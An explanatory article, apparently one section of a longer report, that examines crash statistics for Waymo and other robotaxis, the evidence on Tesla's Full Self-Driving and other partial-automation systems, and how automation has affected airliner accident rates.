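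Waymo also corrects for crashes that people never report. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the police figure by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. IIHS instead tried to remove the Waymo crashes that a person wouldn't have reported. The periods also differ. IIHS used crashes by human drivers in San Francisco from 2022 to 2024, while Chen and colleagues used records from 2022.

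Weighting and underreporting together could make Waymo's benchmark at most about 2.2 times as high as the IIHS one. The remaining factor of about 2.4 must come from differences in the area, the period and how the researchers handled the data. The sources don't give enough detail to work out how much each contributes.

Mixing the two sets of figures shows how far the conclusion depends on these choices:

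| Waymo's injury crashes in San Francisco | Human benchmark | Waymo rate | Human rate | Waymo's rate compared with humans' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's count | Waymo's | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% lower |
| IIHS's count | IIHS's | 0.31 | 1.27 | 76% lower |
| Waymo's count | IIHS's, corrected for unreported crashes | 0.67 | 1.87 | 64% lower |
| Waymo's count | IIHS's | 0.67 | 1.27 | 47% lower |

The last row is unfair to Waymo. It counts every injury anyone alleged in a Waymo crash but only police-recorded injuries in human crashes, and it compares a city taxi service with suburban drivers. Waymo is still well ahead, by too much to be chance, so the benchmark greatly changes the size of the advantage but doesn't remove it. The same is true of serious injuries. Even if Waymo's benchmark for those were five times too high everywhere, human drivers would have had about 12 such crashes to Waymo's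 three.

Time of day is a smaller concern. Waymo (2026) found that fatal crash rates among human drivers rise sharply late at night and at weekends, so a service busy at those hours faces greater risks. Chen and colleagues adjusted San Francisco's crash rates for the hours Waymo drove, which changed the rates by between −2% and +16%.

### Whether driverless cars kill fewer people

Deaths are too rare for the IIHS study to settle this question. Human drivers in its data were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, counting a crash between two drivers twice. That is about 2.2 involvements per 100 million miles, so at the human rate there would have been about 1.1 over Waymo's 50 million miles.

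Waymo had none, but cars exactly as deadly as human drivers would also have had none about a third of the time. When such rare events occur independently and 1.1 are expected, the chance of seeing none is e^−1.1, or about 0.33.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how many miles driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. They took the human rate as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that the driverless rate was no higher, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. Human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance, and the chance of seeing none when three are expected is 5%. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

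In 2016 these distances seemed almost unreachable. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover the first 275 million miles. Waymo had reached 170.7 million by the end of 2025 and drove another 100 million in the next six months, so it must have passed 275 million soon after June 2026. Their benchmark still holds because the American death rate has stayed at around 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026).

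But the 275-million-mile test requires that nobody die, and people have died in crashes involving Waymos. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and killed one person. Waymo does not publish a separate death rate. It says it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result.

A rough calculation supports Waymo on this. At the human rate in the IIHS data, drivers would be involved in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. Waymo had about three crashes that caused serious injury or death. If all three were fatal, cars as deadly as human drivers would still have about a 15% chance of a count that low. A billion miles would be much more informative, because human drivers would be involved in about 22 fatal crashes and cars twice as safe in about 11, a difference that chance would rarely produce. At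 its pace in early 2026, Waymo would reach a billion miles in less than four more years.

Simulation offers indirect evidence. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These results are promising, but Waymo ran the test itself, and a simulation can include only hazards that its designers know how to model.

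### Objections to the comparison

Driverless cars' crashes cause injuries less often partly because some of the cars are empty, with nobody on board to injure. Of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS crashes, 31 were empty, and their crashes caused injuries less often than those of the occupied ones. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) examined driverless crashes across all companies and found that 28% of the more severe ones caused an injury, compared with 66% of similar crashes of human-driven cars. The share was 44% when the driverless car was occupied, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap.

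Some of the Waymos that crashed were empty, which makes the injury figures look better than they should, but not by enough to reverse the comparison with human drivers. In the IIHS study, 15 of the 33 occupied Waymos were in crashes that caused an injury or might have. If the same share of the empty cars' crashes had done so, Waymo would have had about 0.58 injury crashes per million miles, still 61% below the human rate. Empty seats also can't explain why Waymo had fewer crashes of all kinds or fewer airbag deployments.

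A taxi's empty trips to reach passengers do add miles, though, and those miles bring extra crashes. If 40% of Waymo's miles were empty, an illustrative figure, its crash rate per mile of passenger travel would be 0.32 ÷ 0.6, or 53% of the human rate per vehicle mile. Teoh and colleagues warn that the public benefit could shrink or reverse if robotaxis add to traffic. Empty miles matter little to a passenger choosing between a Waymo and an Uber, since human taxi drivers also travel empty between fares.

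The comparison leaves out freeways (motorways) because Waymo did not drive on them without a human driver during the IIHS study. The researchers also removed freeway crashes and miles from the human figures, so the comparison is fair, but only for ordinary streets. In *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues have since built benchmarks for human drivers on freeways, but Waymo says its freeway mileage is still limited. The current results don't cover driving in snow either, because Waymo's cities get hardly any.

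IIHS also had to rely on Waymo for the number of miles, and an exaggerated figure would make the company's crash rate look too low. But Waymo's 64 crashes over 50 million miles would match the human rate only if the true mileage were about 16 million, a threefold overstatement. Bias in the crash reports is harder to rule out, because the companies write them. Jang used a language model to sort the accounts and found that it tended to follow the company's version. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the driverless vehicle had struck the other one, but the model classified only seven that way.

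Jang's main results don't depend on mileage because he compared the types of crashes rather than how often they happened. The share of driverless-car crashes that involved a single vehicle was between 19% and 56% of the share for human-driven cars, depending on the definitions used. In the more severe rear-end collisions, driverless cars struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle struck them, whereas human-driven cars strike and are struck equally often. These proportions can't show that driverless cars crash less, but they fit the IIHS finding that the cars seldom run into things.

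Some critics object to comparing driverless cars with the average human driver, because that average includes people who are drunk, texting or half asleep. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* traces much of the dispute over robotaxi safety to this choice of benchmark. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on roads as they are, drunk drivers included. The company has a model of a sober driver who is watching the hazard, but it can't calculate a real crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive. Teoh and colleagues consider both comparisons legitimate and add that beating human drivers doesn't in itself make a car safe.

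The right benchmark depends on the decision. A city deciding whether to allow robotaxis should probably use the average driver's crash rate, since robotaxis would join ordinary traffic. A careful driver deciding whether to ride in one instead of driving should use her own. If she really crashes half as often as average, a Waymo would still crash 36% less often than she does, by the IIHS figures. She would have to be more than three times as safe as average to do better than the Waymo.

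In confusing situations, a Waymo car can request information about the scene from a remote worker. Waymo says that the car still does the driving and that an outside auditor has confirmed this. The crash figures include the effects of this help, good or bad, so they are a fair measure of the service people ride in. They don't show how well the cars would drive if the connection failed or if a fleet grew faster than its remote staff.

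### Cruise, Zoox and Tesla

A passenger who trusts another company's robotaxi because of Waymo's record is guessing. According to IIHS, Waymo is the only company that voluntarily reports its driverless mileage, so nobody outside the other companies can calculate their crash rates.

Cruise's cars had 50 crashes that IIHS judged a person might have reported to the police, 41 of them with no driver on board. The researchers thought the Cruise car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 22% of those 41 crashes, compared with 16% for driverless Waymos. The numbers are too small to show that Cruise's cars drove worse, and most of their crashes happened on San Francisco's slower streets.

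One crash ended Cruise's driverless service. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which braked but still struck her. Engineers whom Cruise hired to investigate found that the car had misclassified the collision as a side impact. It therefore tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. An attentive human driver would very probably have known that she was under the car. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and NHTSA later penalised the company for leaving the dragging out of its crash reports. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

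The case also matters for the crash statistics because it shows that a company may withhold the worst part of a report. The crash was only the second to shut down a driverless programme, after the fatal Uber crash in Arizona in 2018.

Zoox, which Amazon owns, had ten potentially reportable crashes in the IIHS data. The researchers recorded none of them as driverless, so they can't be used to judge how Zoox's cars perform without a human operator. Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, after the IIHS study period. At first an employee rode in the front passenger seat and could stop the car, so Tesla's early record is also a poor measure of how its cars perform on their own.

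### Waymo's mistakes in 2026

Cars with a low crash rate can still make serious mistakes. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board opened investigations. Waymo said that the child had run out from behind a parked vehicle, and that its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. Using its own model, the company estimated that an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If this is right, the car did better than a person would have. But the model covers only braking, and investigators may also ask whether 17 mph was too fast beside a school at drop-off time.

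Responsibility is clearer in some other crashes. The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* describes a collision in Phoenix on 16 November 2026, in which an oncoming vehicle hit a stationary Waymo at speed and pushed it into another. Three people went to hospital, and the driver of the oncoming vehicle was in critical condition. Comparisons that ignore fault count crashes like this against Waymo, even though the stationary car could hardly have avoided being hit.

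The school bus violations are more worrying, because crash rates barely reflect them. American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights to let children cross. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that Austin's school district documented 19 cases of Waymos illegally passing its buses, including one in which the car stopped briefly, then drove on while a pupil was crossing. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more. In December 2025 Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles for a software fix, which it said had already reached every car by mid-November.

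In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the fix. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, so these violations had added nothing to its crash rate. Human drivers pass stopped school buses too, and the districts' counts don't show who does it more often per mile. But Waymo's cars share their software, so a mistake, unlike one person's bad habit, can recur across a fleet of thousands until the company finds a fix that works.

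## Do cars that need a supervising driver crash less?

There is no good evidence that partial automation (Level 2) makes cars crash either less or more often. Waymo's record can't settle this because its cars are driverless, and researchers rarely know whether a Level 2 system was on when a car crashed or how many miles drivers had covered with it on.

### Nissans and BMWs with and without the system

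In *Convenience or safety system?*, a study for IIHS, Cicchino (2024) compared cars of the same models with and without partial automation. The cars were Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019, and BMWs and Minis from 2013 to 2017. Cicchino matched the makers' lists of each car's equipment to police crash records from 17 US states and to mileage estimated from odometer readings, then adjusted for state, model year, and the driver's age and sex.

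She counted only the crashes that partial automation might prevent, in which a car ran into the back of another or drifted out of its lane. Simpler devices are also meant to prevent these crashes. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes when a collision is close, and lane departure prevention steers a drifting car back. The table therefore compares cars that had both partial automation and the relevant simpler device with cars that had only the simpler device.

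| Cars and crash type | Roads | Crash rate with partial automation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nissan, rear-end | Freeways | 26% lower | 45% lower to no difference |
| Nissan, rear-end | Limits of 35 mph or less | 43% lower | 59% to 20% lower |
| Nissan, lane departure | Freeways | 25% lower | 44% lower to no difference |
| Nissan, lane departure | Limits of 35 mph or less | 31% lower | 49% to 7% lower |
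| BMW and Mini, lane departure | Freeways | 11% lower | 32% lower to 17% higher |

Nissans with ProPILOT Assist, the company's system, had encouraging freeway results, but something else about the cars or their owners probably explains much of the difference. These Nissans did at least as well on slow roads, where the system should make little difference. Drivers seldom use it there, and below 37 mph its lane steering works only behind another vehicle.

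Better headlights may be part of the explanation. According to IIHS (2024), Rogues of that age had poorly rated headlights unless the buyer chose a premium package, and Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have the better ones. The gap in lane-departure crashes was also widest in the dark.

Cicchino knew each group's total mileage but not how much of it was on freeways, which weakens the slow-road check. If buyers of ProPILOT Assist did more of their driving on freeways, they would have crashed less on slow roads because they drove there less, and the study would have underestimated the system's benefit on freeways.

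She also knew only which cars had the system, not when drivers switched it on. In a trial of Volvo's system that she cites, drivers used it for 8% to 20% of their freeway miles on average. If a system halved the crash rate while it was on, but drivers used it for only 20% of their miles, crashes would fall by about 10%, which a study of this size could easily miss.

Insurance claims are consistent with this. In 2021 the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), IIHS's sister organisation, found that Rogues with AEB and a collision warning had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's vehicles. Adding ProPILOT Assist brought no further reduction. The 2021 results did not support an earlier HLDI bulletin's conclusion that ProPILOT Assist prevented crashes.

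For BMWs and Minis, AEB and a collision warning were associated with a 13% reduction in these claims. The reduction was 25% for cars that also had adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead. But those cars also had a more capable version of AEB, so the cruise control may not explain the larger reduction. Adding lane steering made no significant difference. HLDI couldn't separate freeway crashes from minor bumps in town, so it could have missed a small benefit on freeways.

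Both studies concern early systems, and newer ones may do better. But even a perfect freeway-only system could prevent only a small share of crashes. In 2021, 6% of police-reported crashes in the United States were rear-end collisions or unintended lane departures on interstates. If drivers used the system for half their interstate miles, it could prevent at most about 3% of all police-reported crashes. This limit doesn't apply to systems that also drive on city streets, such as Tesla's.

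### The stronger evidence for emergency braking

Cicchino did find a large benefit from automatic emergency braking (AEB) using this method. Nissan Rogues with AEB and a collision warning rear-ended other vehicles on freeways 49% less often than Rogues without them (confidence interval 29% to 64%). Studies covering several carmakers have found almost the same reduction on all roads.

Most drivers leave AEB on all the time, but they have to switch partial automation on. Drivers with AEB also still steer and judge distances themselves, so they have every reason to watch the road, and the brake helps only if they miss something. Partial automation may prevent some crashes but allow others because the driver has stopped watching, and crash rates show only the net effect.

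Jennifer Homendy made a similar comparison at a National Transportation Safety Board hearing in March 2026 on two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise. In *Why hands-free systems in self-driving cars aren’t actually safer*, Funk (2026) reports that Homendy called systems like BlueCruise primarily convenience features and said that automatic braking had proved effective at reducing deaths. Cars with partial automation usually have automatic braking too, so an owner could easily think the steering system had prevented a crash when the braking had.

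### Tesla's claim of a sevenfold advantage

Tesla claims a far larger benefit for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a Level 2 system that changes lanes, makes turns and follows a route through city streets. Its *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* page advertises "7x fewer major and minor collisions". Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025) reports that Teslas using FSD in North America had 715 major collisions in more than 3.6 billion miles, or one every 5.1 million miles. Tesla estimates the US average at one every 0.7 million miles.

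In 2025, Tesla's executives claimed that its cars were ten times safer with the system on. Reuters (2026) asked 11 traffic-safety researchers to review the company's method, and ten of them called the result misleading marketing.

One problem is that Tesla counts crashes differently for its own cars than for the US average. For its own cars, it mostly counts crashes in which an airbag deployed. The US average includes any crash after which a passenger vehicle needed towing, and many of those are too mild to set off an airbag. When Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, redid the tenfold comparison for Reuters using airbag crashes for both, Tesla's advantage shrank to about threefold.

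Tesla replies that the tow-away data come closest of the federal sources to its own definition of a major collision. It also notes that unreported crashes make the average driver look safer. But the same federal source records whether airbags deployed, so Tesla could have compared crashes of the same kind.

Vehicle age also favours Tesla. Its cars are 4.1 years old on average, while the average US vehicle is 12.8 years old and less likely to have automatic emergency braking or blind-spot monitoring.

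Comparing Teslas using FSD with other Teslas removes much of the effect of age and of the mismatched crash definitions, and Tesla calls this the most valid comparison. Koopman's *New Tesla FSD safety data* makes this comparison with Tesla's highway figures. Teslas with FSD on went 8.9 million miles between major collisions, compared with about 5 million for Teslas driven manually with active safety features such as AEB and 1.5 million for the US average. Teslas with FSD on therefore look 5.9 times as safe as the average vehicle but only 1.8 times as safe as modern Teslas driven without it. Those manually driven Teslas already look 3.3 times as safe as average, for reasons other than FSD.

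### How road type can create a false advantage

Suppose drivers have one crash per million miles on freeways and four per million on city streets. Someone who splits their miles equally between the two averages 2.5 crashes per million miles. Now suppose 90% of the miles people drive with an automated system are on freeways and 10% are on city streets, and the system doesn't change the crash rate on either. With the system on, they average 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 crashes per million miles. The system looks 48% safer only because people use it mostly on freeways.

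Tesla's European figures contain a real example of this. *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026) gives figures for customers in five countries between April and August 2026, alongside those for manually driven Teslas with active safety features on.

| Roads | Crashes with FSD | Million km with FSD | Crashes by hand | Million km by hand | Crashes per million km, FSD and by hand |
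|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 3 | 65.5 | 137 | 578.1 | 0.05 and 0.24 |
| Other roads | 9 | 36.6 | 490 | 717.6 | 0.25 and 0.68 |
| All roads | 12 | 102.1 | 627 | 1,295.7 | 0.12 and 0.48 |

Tesla divides the overall crash rate for manual driving in Europe by the overall rate with FSD, and claims 4.1 times fewer crashes with FSD. But drivers covered 64% of their FSD distance on highways, where crashes are less frequent, compared with 45% of their manual distance. At the manual rates for each type of road, they would have had about 41 crashes over the FSD distance. They had 12, which is about 3.4 times fewer. The remaining gap is too large to be chance.

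Dividing roads into highways and other roads is still crude, because a highway may be an interstate or a much more dangerous rural road with junctions. Koopman suggests that death rates on these two kinds of highway can differ by a factor of five or more. Tesla's separate US averages for highways and other roads don't help much either, because the federal data have no comparable split and Tesla estimated one from the pattern of crashes in its own manually driven cars.

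### Choosing when to use it, and taking over

Drivers also decide when to switch FSD on. Research suggests they often avoid such systems in complicated traffic, where the technology feels unsafe. Koopman adds that FSD reportedly turns off in sun glare, which also makes driving harder for people. These difficult miles then count as manual driving. Compared with other Tesla owners, people who pay for FSD may also be more mature drivers or live where the roads are better. A fair test would have the same people drive the same roads in similar conditions with the system on and off.

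Tesla's early European research was a less fair test. Claims Journal's *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026) reports that the research compared Tesla's professional drivers using Full Self-Driving (FSD) with ordinary owners driving by hand. The professionals had driven too few miles for Tesla to estimate a crash rate, so it counted events such as hard braking and honking. Seven researchers who reviewed the work said it provided no evidence that FSD prevents fatal crashes.

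A crash soon after a driver takes over can be counted as either automated or manual, depending on the time window used. Tesla counts a crash against FSD if the system was on at impact or within the five seconds before it, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. Tesla would count a crash as manual even if FSD had steered the car into a closed lane and the driver grabbed the wheel seven seconds before it hit a barrier. The longer window can wrongly include manual crashes, such as a collision at a junction 25 seconds after the driver switched the system off on the slip road.

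When a driver takes over in time to prevent a crash, the system's failure doesn't appear in crash counts. Former Tesla employees told Reuters that they had seen videos of drivers taking over at the last second when FSD failed to recognise pedestrians on crossings. Crash rates for supervised cars therefore reflect the driver and the system together, not the system alone.

In November 2025, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, confused the safety of supervised driving with the safety of unsupervised driving. He told shareholders that Tesla would look closely at the safety statistics and then, within a month or two, let drivers text at the wheel. Statistics from supervised driving can't justify that, because a driver who is texting isn't supervising. Six months later, Tesla still had not allowed texting.

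Some of the worst crashes may be missing from Tesla's figures. Tesla's cars report crashes automatically, but Koopman knows of several fatal ones for which Tesla said it received no data because the damage was so severe. Most of the problems he lists make FSD look safer than it is, but nobody can work out by how much without Tesla's data. He concludes that a fair comparison might or might not find FSD more dangerous than driving without it.

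### Who has asked Tesla for proof

On 16 June 2026, US senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA whether it had ever checked Tesla's claims. Their letter, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), also asked whether the agency had obtained the data behind the claims and why it let Tesla black out details of its crash reports. The senators asked for answers by 6 July, but NHTSA does not seem to have replied publicly. NHTSA had already said that the crash reports it collects serve as an early warning of defects and are unsuited to comparing companies' safety.

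Tesla has used similar figures in Europe. According to Reuters' *Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026), Tesla sent Swedish officials slides claiming that Teslas using FSD travel more than seven times as far between crashes as the average US driver. Tesla also claimed that FSD could have saved 32,000 lives, a figure that assumes FSD-equipped Teslas replace every vehicle in the United States, including lorries and motorcycles. Tesla did not respond to Reuters.

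The Dutch regulator, which approved Tesla's FSD in April 2026, says it relies on its own tests, not marketing claims. According to the European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (2026), EU countries may vote on wider approval on 15 December. Tesla now calls the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" there.

### NHTSA's investigations

NHTSA can look for a dangerous defect without knowing whether FSD raises or lowers the overall crash rate. Its investigation EA26002 concerns glare, fog and dust, which can blind the cameras that FSD depends on. The agency began a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 and upgraded it in March 2026 to an engineering analysis, a step it must take before it can seek a recall. KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* reports that the investigation covers most Teslas on US roads.

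NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, Tesla's FSD did not detect that its cameras were impaired, or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. In several, it also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla started work on an update to its detection software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA thinks Tesla may have under-reported such crashes because of gaps in its data.

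The case was still open on 2 July, when NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency wrote that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD could no longer detect hazards, or that they had to step in. It asked for more material on an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", because Tesla had stopped using radar in 2021. It also asked for the monthly mileage of Tesla's cars in each driving mode.

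In October 2025, NHTSA opened a separate investigation covering 2.88 million Teslas and more than 50 reports of traffic violations under FSD, including driving through red lights and turning into oncoming traffic. The investigation was still active in May 2026, as was another into whether Tesla's 2023 recall of Autopilot had worked.

### Why fatal crashes can't settle it without miles

Carmakers must tell NHTSA about certain crashes in which a Level 2 system was on within 30 seconds of impact, including those that killed or injured someone. Lambert (2026) found in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* that Tesla blacks out the description of nearly every crash it reports. He has been identifying the fatal ones by matching the remaining details to local news.

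*A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (2026) describes one crash, in which a Model 3 killed an 82-year-old in New Jersey. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two others, in which Teslas had stopped in live traffic lanes. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further cases in November. The records show that Autopilot or FSD was on at or shortly before impact, but not whether it caused the crash or what the driver was doing.

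Tesla accounts for about 85% of all Level 2 crash reports, or nearly 4,000 crashes. This may be only because its customers use such systems more than other makers' customers do. If Tesla drivers account for 95% of all Level 2 miles, other makers' cars crash more than three times as often per mile as Teslas. If they account for 70%, Teslas crash about 2.4 times as often per mile as the others. Homendy also warned against concluding from the count that Tesla's system is worse, because Tesla is much better than other companies at reporting crashes.

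NHTSA doesn't require companies to report their mileage along with their crashes. The figures it requested from Tesla in July would be enough to calculate a crash rate for each driving mode. But the agency didn't ask Tesla to divide the miles by road type, so those rates would still make whichever mode people use most on freeways look safer.

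## Has automation made flying safer than pilots alone could?

Airliners with more automation have far fewer fatal accidents than earlier ones, and automation is probably part of the reason. Its share is hard to determine because engines, training and warning systems improved over the same decades. Accident records also can't show how well pilots would do on their own, since even the first jet airliners had simple autopilots.

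### Fatal accidents by generation of airliner

Researchers have reliable counts of how much each type of aircraft is used, which they lack for Level 2 cars. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) uses flight counts to compare four generations of Western-built jets.

| Generation | In service from | What was new | Fatal accidents per million flights | Aircraft destroyed or written off per million flights |
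|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Early autopilots, with dials and gauges | 2.45 | 4.48 |
| 2 | 1964 | More elaborate autopilots and autothrottles | 1.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays, flight management computers, terrain warnings | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 1988 | Electronic controls with envelope protection | 0.04 | 0.10 |

Each rate is a ten-year average. The first-generation average ends in about 1981 and the second-generation average in about 2008, when few of those jets were still flying. The third- and fourth-generation averages end in 2025. At these rates, third-generation jets have about one fatal accident per 7 million flights, and fourth-generation jets have about one per 25 million.

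The fourth-generation rate of 0.04 per million flights represents fewer than ten fatal accidents in a decade, since these jets made about 21 million flights in 2025 and their traffic has been growing. The rate excludes Air India flight 171, a Boeing 787 that crashed after take-off in June 2025 and killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet established the cause. Including it would add only about 0.005 to the ten-year average.

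Totals for a single year depend much more on such choices. Airbus counts three fatal accidents in 2025. The airline association IATA counts eight, with 394 deaths, according to AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*. IATA's count includes Air India 171 and some types of aircraft that Airbus leaves out.

Airbus also excludes sabotage, terrorism and suicide. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot deliberately crashed an Airbus A320, killing all 150 people on board. The crash had nothing to do with the aircraft's reliability, but it matters when comparing pilots with machines, because an aircraft without a pilot couldn't crash in that way.

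Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), which sorts accidents by model rather than by generation, also shows that the fatal accident rate was 60% lower in 2016–2025 than in the decade before, while the number of flights rose by 22%.

### What else changed

Declines in specific types of accident are better evidence for automation than accident totals. Envelope protection should mainly prevent loss of control, and Airbus' *Accident Rates* reports 91% fewer fatal accidents of this type per flight for fourth-generation aircraft than for the third generation. The fourth generation has had none in the past decade, though it had earlier ones, including Air France 447 in 2009. More reliable engines or better air traffic control would not obviously have produced such a large difference in this category alone. But the 91% compares averages over each generation's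 whole history, so the third-generation figure includes accidents from the 1980s, when training was different.

Crews also flew working aircraft into the ground 87% less often in the third generation than in the second. Airbus credits better navigation displays and the terrain warning system. The system warns pilots to climb, but they normally still fly the aircraft themselves, as they do after a collision warning. Much of this gain therefore came from better-informed pilots rather than from automation taking over the controls.

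Third- and fourth-generation jets now fly in the same airspace under the same controllers, so comparing them over the same years removes many other influences. In 2025 the third generation made 41% of the world's 35.2 million flights and the fourth made 59%. If third-generation jets had made all of those flights at their average accident rate, there would have been about 4.9 fatal accidents. With each generation's actual share of flights and average rate, the expected number is about 2.9. By this estimate, the newer jets prevent about two fatal accidents a year.

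Automation can't explain all of that difference, as the accidents show. All three fatal accidents that Airbus counted in 2025 involved third-generation jets. One was a 34-year-old cargo aircraft whose engine came off the wing on take-off, which envelope protection would not have prevented. Another was a 32-year-old cargo aircraft that veered off the runway and hit a ground vehicle. The third was a regional jet that collided with an army helicopter.

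Airbus also has a commercial interest in this comparison, since its own aircraft made 79% of fourth-generation flights. Airbus classes Boeing's 737 MAX, which is still in production, as third-generation. That generation's worst accidents include the 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which an automatic system repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down.

Most of the improvement came before the fourth generation, and it had many causes. PARC/CAST (2013), a working group that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up with airlines, manufacturers and researchers, credits automated systems with important gains in safety. It also lists other causes, including more reliable engines, better simulators, standard procedures, training in teamwork, and the sharing of safety data. The US government and industry launched a joint safety plan in 1998, and by 2007 the death rate in American commercial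 aviation had fallen by 83%. The plan combined many measures, so the fall can't be credited to any one of them.

The NASA report *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019) explains why this problem gets worse as flying gets safer. When fatal accidents happen about once in 10 million flights, the effect of one safety measure can take up to six years to show in the statistics. By then, airlines, manufacturers and regulators will have made thousands of other changes.

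### The failures that pilots catch

Human error plays a part in up to 80% of aviation accidents, according to Holbrook and colleagues. Some people conclude from this that removing pilots would prevent most accidents. When Uber was planning air taxis, for example, it argued that since pilot error was a leading cause of deaths, the safest course was to reach full autonomy as quickly as possible.

The argument has the same flaw as the claim about human error and 94% of car crashes. It counts the accidents pilots cause but not the ones they prevent. Holbrook and colleagues compare this with a mistake that military planners nearly made in the Second World War. The planners mapped the bullet holes on returning aircraft and intended to put armour where the holes were. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that aircraft hit elsewhere had not come back, so the armour should go where the returning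 aircraft had no holes.

Suppose pilots cause *e* accidents per million flights and prevent *s*. A machine that replaced them would eliminate the accidents they cause but would have to handle the emergencies they now resolve. If it resolved a share *h* of those emergencies and caused *n* new accidents per million flights, the accident rate would change by (1 − *h*)*s* + *n* − *e*. Suppose *e* is 0.08, roughly 80% of today's fatal accident rate, and *s* is 10, an invented figure. Even a machine that caused no new accidents would have to resolve 99.2% of the emergencies to match the pilots.

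Nobody knows the real value of *s*, but people have tried to estimate it. The FAA's working group used reports from trained observers who had sat in the cockpit on 9,155 ordinary flights around the world. Aircraft malfunctions posed a threat on 20% of these flights, and bad weather on almost 60%. Only one flight in ten went as the crew had originally entered it in the flight management computer.

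The group also reviewed 26 accidents and 20 serious incidents that didn't become accidents. Malfunctions were a factor in 15% of the accidents but more than half of the incidents, which is consistent with crews usually preventing malfunctions from causing accidents. But the samples are small, and the group chose cases that involved control of the flight path, so the percentages don't measure how often crews succeed.

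In *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), the American pilots' union ALPA uses the observers' figure to calculate that pilots step in to keep flights safe more than 157,000 times for every accident to which human error contributes. The union seems to have taken 20% of 629,000 safe flights per accident, then divided by 0.8 because error contributes to about 80% of accidents.

This calculation treats every malfunction that pilots handled as an accident prevented, although many would have done no harm if the crew had ignored them. If one malfunction in 1,000 would have caused an accident without the pilots, they prevented about 157 accidents for each one that human error helped to cause. If only one in a million would have, they prevented about 0.16. So the calculation shows that pilots deal with malfunctions very often, but not how many accidents they prevent by doing so.

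NASA's researchers looked for smaller interventions by interviewing pilots and tower controllers and searching recorded flight data. In one recording, a pilot reset the target speed early, which kept the aircraft from being too fast at 1,000 feet. Nobody would normally report this, because nothing went wrong. The pilots and controllers said that adapting to everyday problems was simply part of the job.

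Holbrook and colleagues also cite an analysis of more than 10 million flights into 32 American airports, in which only 12.4% fully followed the published arrival route and altitudes. Some of the others were probably avoiding storms, but the data don't include the reasons. A machine that could only follow the published procedure would have trouble on many flights.

The most dramatic evidence comes from accidents that could have been much worse. *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation* (Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj, 2023), a study for the FAA, examines 14 of them. On United Airlines flight 232 in 1989, the crew lost all normal control of a DC-10 and steered it to an airport by varying the thrust of its engines. More than 180 of the 296 people on board survived. Sarter and colleagues think that even with better technology, pilots will still be needed to handle hidden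 software faults and unforeseen failures.

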